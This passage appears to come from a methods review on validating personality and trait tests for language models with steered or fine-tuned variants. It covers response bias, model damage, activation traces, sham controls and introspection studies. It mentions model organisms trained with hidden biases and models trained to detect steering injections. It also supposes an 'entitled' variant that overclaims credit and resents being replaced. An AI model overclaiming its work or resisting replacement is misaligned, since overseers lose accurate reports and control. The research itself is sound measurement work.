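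The researcher should decide in advance what counts as passing. A reasonable rule would be that people and the judge both rate the high variant above the unmodified model on both tasks. The low variant should score below the unmodified model, unless the unmodified model is already near the bottom of the scale.

### Where checks have disagreed

Fine-tuned variants can show a trait convincingly on a questionnaire but much less so on other measures. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made models more or less extraverted and measured the result with a multiple-choice personality inventory, open-ended answers to described situations, and a classifier trained to infer personality from people's essays. GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers. The fine-tuned variants did well on the inventory but worse on the open-ended answers and the essay classifier. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best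 prompt on those two measures, whereas steering every layer made the inventory results worse. The other Big Five traits showed similar trends. But the study's emotion experiments showed the opposite pattern, so variants do not always do better on a questionnaire.

Prompted variants can show an even larger gap between questionnaire scores and behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models either an agreeable persona or their default prompt, then tested whether the models' scores predicted which one they had. The coefficients were between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, where 0 would mean that the score had no predictive value, but only between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. A persona high in self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores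 but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

These behaviours may have been poor checks, since an agreeable model need not give up its moral opinions. In a later paper, Kocielnik and Han point out that even in people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. With a correlation of 0.20, two groups of people two standard deviations apart on the trait would differ by only 0.4 standard deviations on the behaviour (own calculation). A single task could easily miss such a difference, which is a good reason to use several.

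Self-reports have predicted behaviour poorly even when the questions were more closely matched to it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire items into scenarios about the same tendencies and used human raters to confirm the link, but found that self-reports did not predict behaviour. The LLM-native study used questions about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers, but self-reports correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of behaviour. Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51, so the raters were detecting something consistent that the questionnaire missed. Both studies compared ordinary models, and manufactured variants might behave differently.

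Trained variants provide a little evidence too. *Behaviour*, an unreviewed page with no named author from the project Personality in weight space, covers 134 trait adapters for a small Qwen model. It reports correlations between questionnaire scores and blind-judged behaviour from −0.23 to +0.40 across 100 traits. The −0.23 compares neuroticism on the questionnaire with judged emotional stability, its opposite, so it may indicate weak agreement.

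The strongest evidence comes from steering, because researchers can apply the same change while the model answers a questionnaire and while it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two questionnaires and two games, in which the model chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. They counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and fell well outside the range produced by random vectors.

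| Source of the steering vector | Clear effect on questionnaires | Clear effect on games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

A vector made from trait descriptions, which is the usual way to make a persona vector, changed what the models reported about themselves without clearly changing how they played the games. Berg and Lulla's label-searched features had a similar effect on one behavioural task. Vectors made from task instructions seemed to change both self-reports and play, but only 32 per cent of their effect on the games remained after the researchers removed surface cues, mainly about choosing larger quantities, from the vectors.

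The vectors made from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on the game they came from, but only 7 per cent of that effect carried over to the balloon game. A researcher who checked such a variant with the original game alone would have called it a risk-taker. A behavioural check that uses only one task is therefore not enough to establish a trait, however clear the result.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector that changed self-report with one that changed behaviour. Reversing the self-report vector made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Such a variant would score high on one check and low on the other. The experiments cover only risk-taking in fairly small models, and each game involved single decisions, so entitlement in a large chatbot could work differently. Fine-tuning may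 also link self-report and behaviour better than steering does. In earlier work they cite, models fine-tuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

### What to conclude when checks conflict

Suppose the variant fine-tuned for high entitlement claims half the credit for a quarter of the work, but its handover notes to a replacement are as gracious and complete as the unmodified model's. The fine-tuning may have taught the model only to claim credit, without making it entitled. Claiming credit and resenting replacement may also be separate tendencies in this model rather than parts of a single trait. Or the replacement task may be a bad check for entitlement.

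The task is the easiest of these to test. The researcher can instruct a copy of the model to resent being replaced and see whether the ratings change. If they don't, the problem lies in the task or the scoring, as was probably the case with Berg and Lulla's advice game. If they do, the task can detect at least blatant entitlement, and the variant probably did not show any, though the task might still miss a subtler form.

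Researchers need more variants, made with different techniques and training material, to tell whether the induction failed or the trait is not unitary. If some variants show entitlement in both tasks and in new ones, the original training was too narrow. If some only claim credit and others only resent replacement, the model more likely has two tendencies that people group under one name. The risk-taking results fit this second pattern, since different vectors changed self-report and behaviour, and there was little transfer between the games. But failing to find a variant that shows both forms of entitlement would not prove that none exists.

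The explanation determines how the researcher can use the questionnaire's scores. If the induction failed, the variant is not a high group, so a difference in scores is not evidence that the questionnaire measures entitlement. If the trait is not unitary, the variant can still help to validate a narrower instrument, such as a test of credit-claiming. If the check was invalid, the researcher needs a new check and should report the original result and the reason for dropping it.

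Dropping whichever check disagrees with the questionnaire makes the validation circular again. With five independent checks that each have a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, an unchanged variant will pass at least one 23 per cent of the time (own calculation). The researcher should therefore decide which checks are sound before looking at the variants' questionnaire scores.

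## How a test can separate the groups without measuring the trait

A good manipulation check can show that a variant is more entitled than the unmodified model. It cannot show that the entitlement caused the variant's higher score on the test, because the manipulation may have raised the score in other ways too:

difference in scores = (change in the trait × effect of the trait on the score) + effect of everything else the manipulation changed.

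Known-groups validation measures only the total difference in scores between the groups. The manipulation check provides evidence about how the trait changed, but validity in Borsboom and colleagues' sense depends on the trait's effect on the score. If a variant becomes one unit more entitled and scores 1.5 points higher on a questionnaire, the entitlement may have added all or none of those points. Steering or fine-tuning can also lower the score in other ways, so a sound test could fail because the entitled variant refuses half the questions.

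### Agreement and other response habits

In many questionnaires, agreeing with a statement nearly always counts towards the trait. A variant that agrees more readily with everything then gains points without becoming more entitled. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

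Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. k is 1 for most items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, such as "I deserve no more than anyone else" in an entitlement questionnaire, where agreement indicates a lower level of the trait. The response bias b shifts every answer in the same direction, regardless of the item's content.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with an entitlement of 2 and no bias answers 2 to ordinary items and 4 to reverse-keyed ones. With a bias of 0.5 toward higher answers, it answers 2.5 and 4.5. Its score would be 2.5 on a questionnaire with only ordinary items, but still 2 on one with equal numbers of each kind, because the 4.5 is reverse-scored as 1.5 and the average of 2.5 and 1.5 is 2.

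Meyer and colleagues used this difference to find out why ordinary models' scores vary. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five inventory and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, some items describe a high level of it and others a low level, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, and their averages on the two kinds had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that gave higher numbers on one kind usually gave higher numbers on the other. Meyer and colleagues estimated that response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people.

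Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, so the bias was not simply a tendency to say yes.

Researchers would not detect this problem from reliability statistics. Across 29 instruments, including behavioural tasks about risk, the models' answers looked most consistent on those with few or no reverse-keyed items, where Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. Researchers would normally consider that good. On instruments with a balance of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, consistency was about zero.

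Meyer and colleagues tested models only in their default state, so their study does not show that steering or fine-tuning changes response bias. Those models mostly sat near the midpoint of each trait, so bias accounted for most of the differences between them. Their percentages may therefore be too high for steered or fine-tuned models, which researchers deliberately push apart on the trait.

In at least one small model, steering with vectors unrelated to agreement changed how readily the model said yes. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, added vectors for concepts such as "dust" and "trumpets" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They also asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the vectors shifted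 the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by almost exactly the same amount for both kinds of question (r = 0.999).

Larger models have not shown the same general effect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey injected concept vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. But when they framed unusual questions as in the main experiment, the steered Qwen said yes to some of them. At one setting, it claimed in 29 per cent of its coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A few factual questions may therefore fail to reveal a bias that appears only with questions worded like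 those in the trait test.

A small shift in how strongly a model agrees with test items could affect a known-groups result. The Short Dark Triad has 27 items, five of them reverse-scored. If steering raised a model's agreement with every item by 0.5 points, the total would rise by 0.5 × (22 − 5) / 27, or about 0.31 (own calculation). Berg and Lulla's weaker dose raised their model's total by 0.16. Raising agreement with every item by about a quarter of a point would be enough to produce that increase, though nobody knows whether greater agreement was the cause. Lulla and colleagues guarded against this problem by balancing the answers they trained their variants to give.

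Balanced items give less protection when the unmodified model is already near the bottom of the scale. Suppose half the items are reverse-keyed, and the model answers 1 to every ordinary entitlement item and 5 to every reverse-keyed one. If steering adds a point of agreement, the ordinary answers rise to 2, but the reverse-keyed answers cannot go above 5. The score rises from 1 to 1.5 although the model is no more entitled (own calculation). Chatbots may well start near the bottom on entitlement, so this could be common.

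Selecting items by how well they separate the groups would make the problem worse. If the high variant agrees more with everything, ordinary items will show a larger difference than reverse-keyed ones. A researcher who keeps the items with the largest differences will drop the reverse-keyed items and end up with a purer measure of the tendency to agree, which will probably also have a higher Cronbach's alpha.

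Multiple-choice scenarios avoid the problem of a model's tendency to agree with statements, but a preference for one answer position can affect scores in a similar way. Didenko and colleagues found that the second option was the one that counted towards the value in 129 of the 141 items they could classify in their own benchmark. Any manipulation that made a model more likely to choose the second option would therefore raise the model's score. Their pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, though they lack the records to rule out a small one. They also cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92 per cent of the time.

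### A change in the whole persona

Steering or training a model towards one unpleasant trait often makes it unpleasant in other ways. In Lulla and colleagues' study, training on any one Dark Triad trait raised all three. Many statements that express entitlement are also rude or contemptuous, so a variant that has become more hostile but no more entitled will agree with more of them. An LLM judge rating its conversations may also mistake its hostile tone for entitlement.

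Berg and Lulla's stronger dose changed the Dark Triad scores, callousness and the rest of the empathy questionnaire all at once. Enjoyment of other people's suffering rose from 1.25 to 2.33 out of 5, the wish to help others fell from 5.00 to 4.00, and the claimed ability to read emotions fell from 3.92 to 3.50. If a researcher had relabelled the enjoyment scale as a measure of narcissism, it would have passed a known-groups check with a larger difference than the narcissism subscale, which rose by 0.36.

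The moral dilemmas in the same study show how a scoring rule can exaggerate a general shift. Berg and Lulla counted any answer of 4 or 5 as endorsing harm. Under the stronger dose, every such answer was exactly 4, both when the harm achieved little and when it achieved a lot. The steered model's answers had moved just far enough to count as endorsements, and they no longer distinguished the two versions of those dilemmas. The percentage would have risen by the same amount if the model had endorsed harm strongly.

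Balanced items do not remove this problem. A hostile variant agrees more with "People should do as I say" and less with "I treat everyone as an equal", which is the same pattern a rise in entitlement would produce. Meyer and colleagues make a similar point about social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks best. It pushes ordinary and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, so their method counts it as part of the trait. A variant that no longer favors the answers that look best could therefore score high on entitlement even on a perfectly balanced questionnaire.

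Some evidence suggests that desirability affects models' scores. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compared ordinary rating scales with a format in which models chose between two statements of equal desirability. Across nine models, the paired format reduced desirable responding, and its scores still tracked the personalities the researchers had assigned. The study covered the Big Five, and pairs of equal desirability may be harder to write for entitlement, since few statements of entitlement sound good.

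If the test gives a bad-tempered model the same score as one that expects deference, a developer can't tell from the score which problem to fix. It may still be reasonable to count some of the rise as entitlement, because people who think they deserve special treatment are often unpleasant when they don't get it. Separating hostility from the trait matters even more for self-promotion, which can be friendly.

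### Damage to the model

Researchers call a model organism damaged when training has harmed abilities unrelated to the behaviour they wanted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that installing the behaviour is not enough. They propose three criteria, each of which compares the organism with the original model.

| Criterion | Measurements |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | How often it appears when it should, and how often when it should not |
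| General ability survives | Knowledge tests such as MMLU, and an LLM judge's grades for ordinary chat |
| The output looks natural | Whether a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original's, and whether its activations reveal the training topic |

Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects. All measured how often the intended behaviour appeared, but none fully measured general chat ability. Wang and colleagues also cite Tan and colleagues, who found that many released organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from.

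To see how much damage this leaves unnoticed, Wang and colleagues examined 80 released variants of Gemma 2, a small, two-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained the variants to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. On average, the variants kept 85.7 per cent of the original's chat quality. They scored 46.7 per cent for natural reasoning, where 100 would mean that a judge could not tell their solutions to maths problems from the original's. If the scale is linear from guessing to perfect detection, the judge was right about 77 per cent of the time (own calculation). One variant wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision, because it had been trained on one-word answers.

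These figures describe one group of small models with an unusually narrow task, so other organisms may be less damaged. But two variants can show the target behaviour at the same rate and still differ in how damaged they are. Wang and colleagues describe two variants from another collection that both showed the intended behaviour 71 per cent of the time, but one answered ordinary chat questions normally and the other repeated itself.

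#### How damage changes a score

Wang and colleagues studied tools for finding hidden behaviours, so applying their results to trait tests is an inference. It is a reasonable one because a questionnaire needs a model that can follow the answer format, and a conversational test needs one that can hold a conversation.

Random answers raise a score that starts low, and researchers also expect a high variant to score higher. On Berg and Lulla's behavioural task, the unsteered model scored 1.38 and the high variant 2.15. The unsteered model would also have averaged 2.15 if it had answered just under half the items at random (own calculation). Random answering did not cause the increase in this case, because it would have given the five runs a standard deviation of about 0.3 or more, and the actual figure was 0.09. A researcher who reports only an average cannot rule out random answering this way.

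Missing answers can have a larger effect. For example, Berg and Lulla's five-feature variant scored higher on the task than any other steered variant, but only three of its 12 items were valid. Whether missing answers raise or lower the average depends on which items are missing. If a variant stops answering the mild items but still answers the provocative ones, its average can rise even though no individual answer has changed.

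In conversation, damage may lower the score instead. A variant that gives one-word replies can hardly boast, so a judge may rate it as modest. But a variant that repeats itself could make the same boast five times, and a judge might count that as a stronger trait. Equal damage to the high and low variants would partly cancel when a researcher compares the two, but it would still distort a comparison with the unmodified model.

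In Wang and colleagues' experiments, damage did not distort results in a consistent direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's sex, age or race influence its medical answers, then tested how well various tools revealed the bias. The tools revealed more bias in models trained towards racial bias when those models had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in models trained towards gender bias when those had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that damage caused the differences, but they do show that a method can look better or worse depending on how well the researchers made the models.

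#### Averaging back towards the original

Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over supervised training, because their supervised organisms lost more medical accuracy. They also recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ for the trained weights, and q for a number between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the variant is fully trained, and at q = 0 it is the original again. If the training used a low-rank adapter, then W₁ = W₀ + sBA, and the formula becomes

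W = W₀ + qsBA.

Averaging is then the same as turning the adapter down, and it needs no further training.

The method works if lowering q reduces the damage faster than it reduces the behaviour. In one organism with an age bias, the biased answer appeared in 72 per cent of the relevant cases at q = 1, and the rate stayed about the same down to q = 0.8. At q = 0.6 and below, it was under Wang and colleagues' minimum. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the original model's, and the naturalness of the reasoning from 91 to 100 per cent. Some of that recovery may have come at values of q too low to keep the bias. But for each of the three biases, among the organisms that still showed it, an averaged one had the best combined score for ability and naturalness.

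For trait tests, researchers could also use q to make weaker and stronger variants from a single training run, instead of saving copies during training. But scores that rise steadily with q would not show that the test measures the trait, because any remaining damage also grows with q.

The naturalness criterion needs some care when the target is a trait. Wang and colleagues installed narrow biases that should never appear in a maths solution. Self-promotion is supposed to show across many situations, so a strongly self-promoting model might praise its own work even in a maths solution. A judge could then distinguish it from the original because the manipulation had worked. To tell whether the judge was detecting the trait or damage to the model, a researcher would have to read the solutions and see how they differed.

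### Traces of the training topic

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference

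δ = activation of the fine-tuned model − activation of the original

for each of the first five pieces of text in a passage. They then translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model name what an activation represents. Among the 20 most likely words, between 20 and 80 per cent were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the kind of training. For a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, the ten most likely included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

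When Minder and colleagues added a larger multiple of δ to the activations, the fine-tuned models wrote text resembling their training data, even in reply to unrelated requests. The researchers also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which identified the general topic or purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

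Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better by keeping baking active all the time. They tested this on three models that had learned false facts from invented documents. In each model, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. All three then predicted their training documents less well. Two predicted unrelated text better, as the explanation implies, and the result for the third was unclear.

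A trait test that reads a model's internals can separate the groups by detecting the topic of the training data instead of the trait. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a high variant on conversations about deserving credit, then tests a probe that scores entitlement from activations. The probe may separate the groups perfectly by scoring the variant higher on every text, even a soup recipe, because the topic of deserving is always slightly active in the variant. The same could happen with a test that counts active sparse-autoencoder features, especially if the researcher chose the features by their labels.

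Questionnaires, behavioural tasks and judged conversations use only the text a model writes, so a trace in the activations can affect their scores only if the topic leaks into the answers. Minder and colleagues had to amplify the traces to make them obvious in the text, which suggests that the leak is usually small. They did not test any trait instruments, so the claims that probes are at risk and that questionnaires are safer are inferences from their results.

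Not all training leaves a readable trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and mixing unrelated web text into the narrow data greatly reduced the trace from narrow training. With equal amounts of web text and narrow data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. The mixing also made some models, especially a small Llama, learn the intended facts less well.

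Wang and colleagues advise against a similar remedy, mixing in chat data. Their medical organisms already had almost no trace, and the chat data made their reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. In one set, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning came out as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original, because the chat data was full of them. The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, since Minder and colleagues mainly studied models with strong traces. A researcher can measure the trace first and mix in other data only if there is a trace to remove.

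### Models that notice the steering

A steered model might respond to the steering itself as well as to the trait in the vector. Several studies have tested whether models are more likely to report an injected vector when there is one. In the usual experiment, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

Lederman and Mahowald ran this experiment with vectors for 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 4 to 32 per cent. Neither model reported one in the 80 trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without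 reliably identifying what it is.

The tendency to say yes makes these results hard to interpret. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At other layers, it reported an injection in itself more often than it said yes to any of the control questions, and Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on those layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found moderate detection with no false alarms, and reports that a simple push towards affirmative answers does not explain the result. The ability was absent in models that had been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants.

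Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions by injecting a vector while the model read one of five sentences, then asking it which sentence that was. At the best layer and strength, Llama-8B identified the right sentence about 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20. In a version with ten sentences, its average over all the layers and strengths they tried was 16.8 per cent, where guessing would give 10. Whether a model detects steering therefore depends heavily on how the researcher steers it, and a trait test may use a setting at which the model detects nothing.

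Training can make models much better at detecting steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report steering, and the best one detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it had not seen in training. The models did not become better at resisting the steering, and on one set of factual questions they were more easily influenced than before. A variant that notices the steering can therefore still show the trait.

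None of these experiments involved a trait test, and in all of them the researchers asked the model about injections. A questionnaire about entitlement has no questions about injections, so the detection rates cannot be applied to it. Steering could still plausibly affect trait scores when the test items are about the model itself. Even vectors for ordinary concepts made Qwen claim that it felt it had hands, and Plisiecki and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores partly reflect how readily they claim an inner life. Steering with almost any vector might therefore raise the score on an item such as "I feel that I am special".

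Fine-tuned variants may be able to describe what training has done to them, as the models fine-tuned on risky choices did. This does not contaminate a questionnaire, because a self-report is supposed to reflect how the respondent behaves. A steered model that notices the steering vector, however, would be reporting on the intervention. To find out whether noticing it affects trait scores, researchers could give a steered model a questionnaire, ask afterwards whether it had detected anything, and compare the scores from runs in which it said yes and runs in which it said no.

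## Controls that tell a valid test from a detector of the manipulation

A questionnaire that responds only to a side effect of the manipulation will usually separate an entitled variant from the unmodified model, just as a valid one would. The separation supports validity only to the extent that valid tests produce it more often:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if valid / chance if only a detector).

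Suppose a researcher thinks the questionnaire is equally likely to be a valid test or only a detector of the manipulation. Suppose also that a valid test would separate the groups 95 per cent of the time and a detector 90 per cent. Seeing the groups separate then raises the probability of validity from 50 per cent to only 51. Ten such results would raise it to 63 per cent if they were independent. They would raise it less in practice, because a detector that responds to one steered variant will probably respond to the next.

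Now suppose the researcher adds sham variants, which are modified by the same technique to the same degree but with no trait content. A valid test might have a 90 per cent chance of separating the trait variants but not the shams, and a detector might have a 10 per cent chance (these figures are also invented). That result would raise the probability that the test is valid from 50 per cent to 90 per cent, and any other result would lower it to 10 per cent.

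A detector might respond to agreement, hostility, damage or traces of the training topic. No single control covers all of these, so the 10 per cent figure is realistic only for side effects that the sham shares with the trait variant.

### Sham variants

For steering, the simplest sham is a random direction scaled to the length of the persona vector. If random directions raise an entitlement score as much as the persona vector does, the test is responding to the disturbance. Researchers need several random directions, because any one of them can have effects of its own. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards either Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, or act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored the models' answers to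 moral dilemmas for both theories. In all three models, random directions lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one.

Persona vectors come from prompts that ask the model to behave in a certain way, and that request may change a test's scores whatever the trait. A random direction also doesn't control for this. A closer sham is a vector made the same way from prompts with no trait in them. Xu and Sun made one from a non-moral paragraph as long as their definitions of the two theories. Steering with it left both scores unchanged, so the extra length of the instructions did not explain their results.

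For fine-tuning, the sham needs neutral data in the same format and on the same subject. Betley and colleagues used such a control when they trained a model on secure code, and they found no misalignment. If the high variant learned from entitled replies to users' corrections, the sham could learn from ordinary replies to the same corrections. This sham would also show whether a probe responds to the subject of corrections instead of entitlement.

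Training the sham on ordinary replies hardly changes its weights, because the unmodified model would already write something similar and so the loss starts low. The sham would then be a weaker manipulation than the high variant, even after the same number of steps. One solution is to use replies that follow an arbitrary rule, such as always writing times in the 24-hour clock, and to train until the weights have changed as much as the high variant's.

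Lulla and colleagues compared their trained variants with unmodified models and low variants but had no sham control. A model that had learned only to give extreme answers, and chose between 1 and 5 at random, would average 3 on every subscale of the Short Dark Triad. That is 0.35 higher than the unmodified models for narcissism and 0.84 higher for psychopathy (own calculation). After narcissism training, the actual rises were 1.04 and 1.20. Extreme answering could therefore account for a third of the rise in narcissism and 70 per cent of the rise in psychopathy. A sham trained to agree or disagree strongly with statements about food and weather would show how much of each rise it did account for.

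Researchers must also show that the sham had little effect, and a non-significant difference doesn't show this. With only a few runs, a sham could raise the score by half a point and the difference could still be non-significant. Xu and Sun dealt with the same problem in their main comparison by setting a margin of one-twelfth of the scale in advance. They called a difference negligible only if the upper end of its confidence interval fell below that margin.

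### Variants high in a different trait

Even a good sham cannot show whether a test responds to entitlement or to something that entitlement shares with other unpleasant traits. For that, researchers need variants high in a different trait, made by the same recipe. Xu and Sun built their experiment around this comparison. For each theory, they subtracted the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply the theory. They then calculated

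specificity = score for the target theory with its own vector − score for the target theory with the rival's vector.

Written instructions separated the theories well. They raised the score for the requested theory and lowered the score for the other, for a combined change of 0.75 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The steering vectors barely separated them. In the main experiment, average specificity was below the one-twelfth margin for every recipe and dose. At the larger dose, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a twentieth to a third of the comparisons.

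On the four dilemmas that guided the design, three steering set-ups raised the target score by a useful amount and clearly beat random vectors, yet their specificity was near zero. A comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed this problem. On new dilemmas, the set-ups did not repeat even their success with the target score.

The vectors were so alike because of how they were made. If s is the average of the two vectors and d is half their difference, then

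Kantian vector = s + d, and utilitarian vector = s − d.

The part that distinguished the theories, d, made up only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length. The shared part, s, resembled the vector for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. An entitlement vector could have the same structure, in which s would represent playing an unpleasant character and d would represent what is specific to entitlement. If hostile variants raise the entitlement score as much as entitled ones do, the test is probably responding to s.

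The same recipe did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the problem does not affect every pair of targets. The evidence on ethics is also limited, because the models were small and the two judge models agreed only weakly on the Kantian score, although both sets of scores supported the same conclusion about specificity.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, extended the comparison from one rival to a whole set of related values. They used Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other, and values on opposite sides conflict. With 20 values, each step round the circle is 18 degrees, so the predicted similarity of two values is

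cos(18° × number of steps between them).

The team compared seven steering methods, mainly in Qwen3.5-9B. Four are activation-based and, like persona vectors, start from differences between activations for contrasting answers. The other three are output-based and derive the vector from an objective for the model's output, such as making the desired answer more probable. Both kinds were about equally good at making the model choose answers that expressed the target value. But in the version of the model without instruction training, the similarities between vectors had a rank correlation with the circle of 0.27 to 0.51 for activation-based methods and only 0.03 to 0.12 for output-based ones. Steering towards one value with activation-based methods also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, while the effects of output-based methods on other values were much less predictable.

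Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the output-based methods find shortcuts that produce the right answers without representing the value. If so, a researcher could use them to make a high group that passes a test of the target value but has little else in common with people who hold it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model's values need not be arranged in the same circle as human values. In the instruction-trained version, which is closer to an ordinary chatbot, the correlation for the activation-based methods was also lower, at 0.20 to 0.33.

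No theory specifies such a complete pattern for entitlement, but researchers can still predict parts of it. An entitled variant should score somewhat higher on a hostility test and about the same on a verbosity test. A hostile variant may score slightly higher on entitlement, but an entitled one should score higher still.

### Graded doses, reversal and matching

Raising the dose in steps helps rule out a chance difference between two variants, but not side effects that grow with the dose. As Berg and Lulla steered more strongly, the total on the Short Dark Triad rose at each step, but the model's claimed ability to read emotions and its stated wish to help others fell just as steadily. If a steady change with dose were enough to validate a scale, each of these scales would count as a valid measure of whatever trait the researcher had named the vector after.

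Large steering coefficients are more informative than small ones, because Bas and Novak found that both the target behaviour and coherence decline there. Scores on a valid test should then fall along with independent ratings of the trait, while scores on a test that detects damage should keep rising.

Reversing the manipulation catches effects that do not depend on its direction. If steering up and steering down both raise a score, the disturbance is a likelier cause than the trait. Researchers can split the effect into two parts:

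directional part = (score steered up − score steered down) / 2

common part = (score steered up + score steered down) / 2 − unsteered score.

Applied to Berg and Lulla's results at +0.4 and −0.4, the formulas give the following figures (own calculation).

| Measure | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Narcissism (1–5) | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
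| Harm endorsed for a small benefit (percentage points) | 4 | 24 |
| Harm endorsed for a large benefit (percentage points) | 7 | 23 |

Machiavellianism responded mostly to the direction of steering. Endorsement of harm responded mostly to steering itself, whatever its direction, so comparing only the high variant with the unsteered model would have been misleading. Psychopathy is harder to interpret because it started near the bottom of its scale, and a score that can rise but hardly fall will show a common part even if nothing is wrong.

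A large directional part does not establish validity either. If steering up makes a model more inclined to agree, or more hostile, steering down may make it less so, and these side effects would then reverse along with the trait. Lulla and colleagues' reversed training has the same limitation, because a model trained to answer as a good person would score low on all three dark traits.

Matching variants on coherence and length rules out two more explanations for a difference in scores. Xu and Sun accepted a steered variant only if coherence and factual accuracy each fell by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and refusals rose by no more than two percentage points. Length matters mainly for conversations, because judges may give longer replies higher scores. But entitled replies may be long because they contain complaints and demands, so keeping only the short ones might discard the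 clearest examples of the trait. It is safer to match whole variants by adjusting the dose, and to use a separate verbose variant to measure how length alone affects the score.

### The same trait by several methods

The strongest control is to induce each of several traits with each of several techniques. This adapts a design from Campbell and Fiske's (1959) *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they wanted to give researchers a practical procedure because the theoretical network of predictions in construct validity did not provide one.

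In the original design, researchers measure at least two distinct traits in the same people by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. In an invented example, they measure entitlement and verbosity by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. The two measures of entitlement should correlate well, say at 0.55. The entitlement and verbosity questionnaires might correlate at 0.30 simply because the same people filled in both. The entitlement questionnaire and friends' ratings of verbosity, which share neither trait nor method, might correlate at 0.10.

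Campbell and Fiske used "convergent validity" to mean agreement between different measures of one trait, and "discriminant validity" to mean a test's independence from other traits. If the two questionnaires had correlated at 0.60 and the two measures of entitlement at only 0.20, the scores would mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

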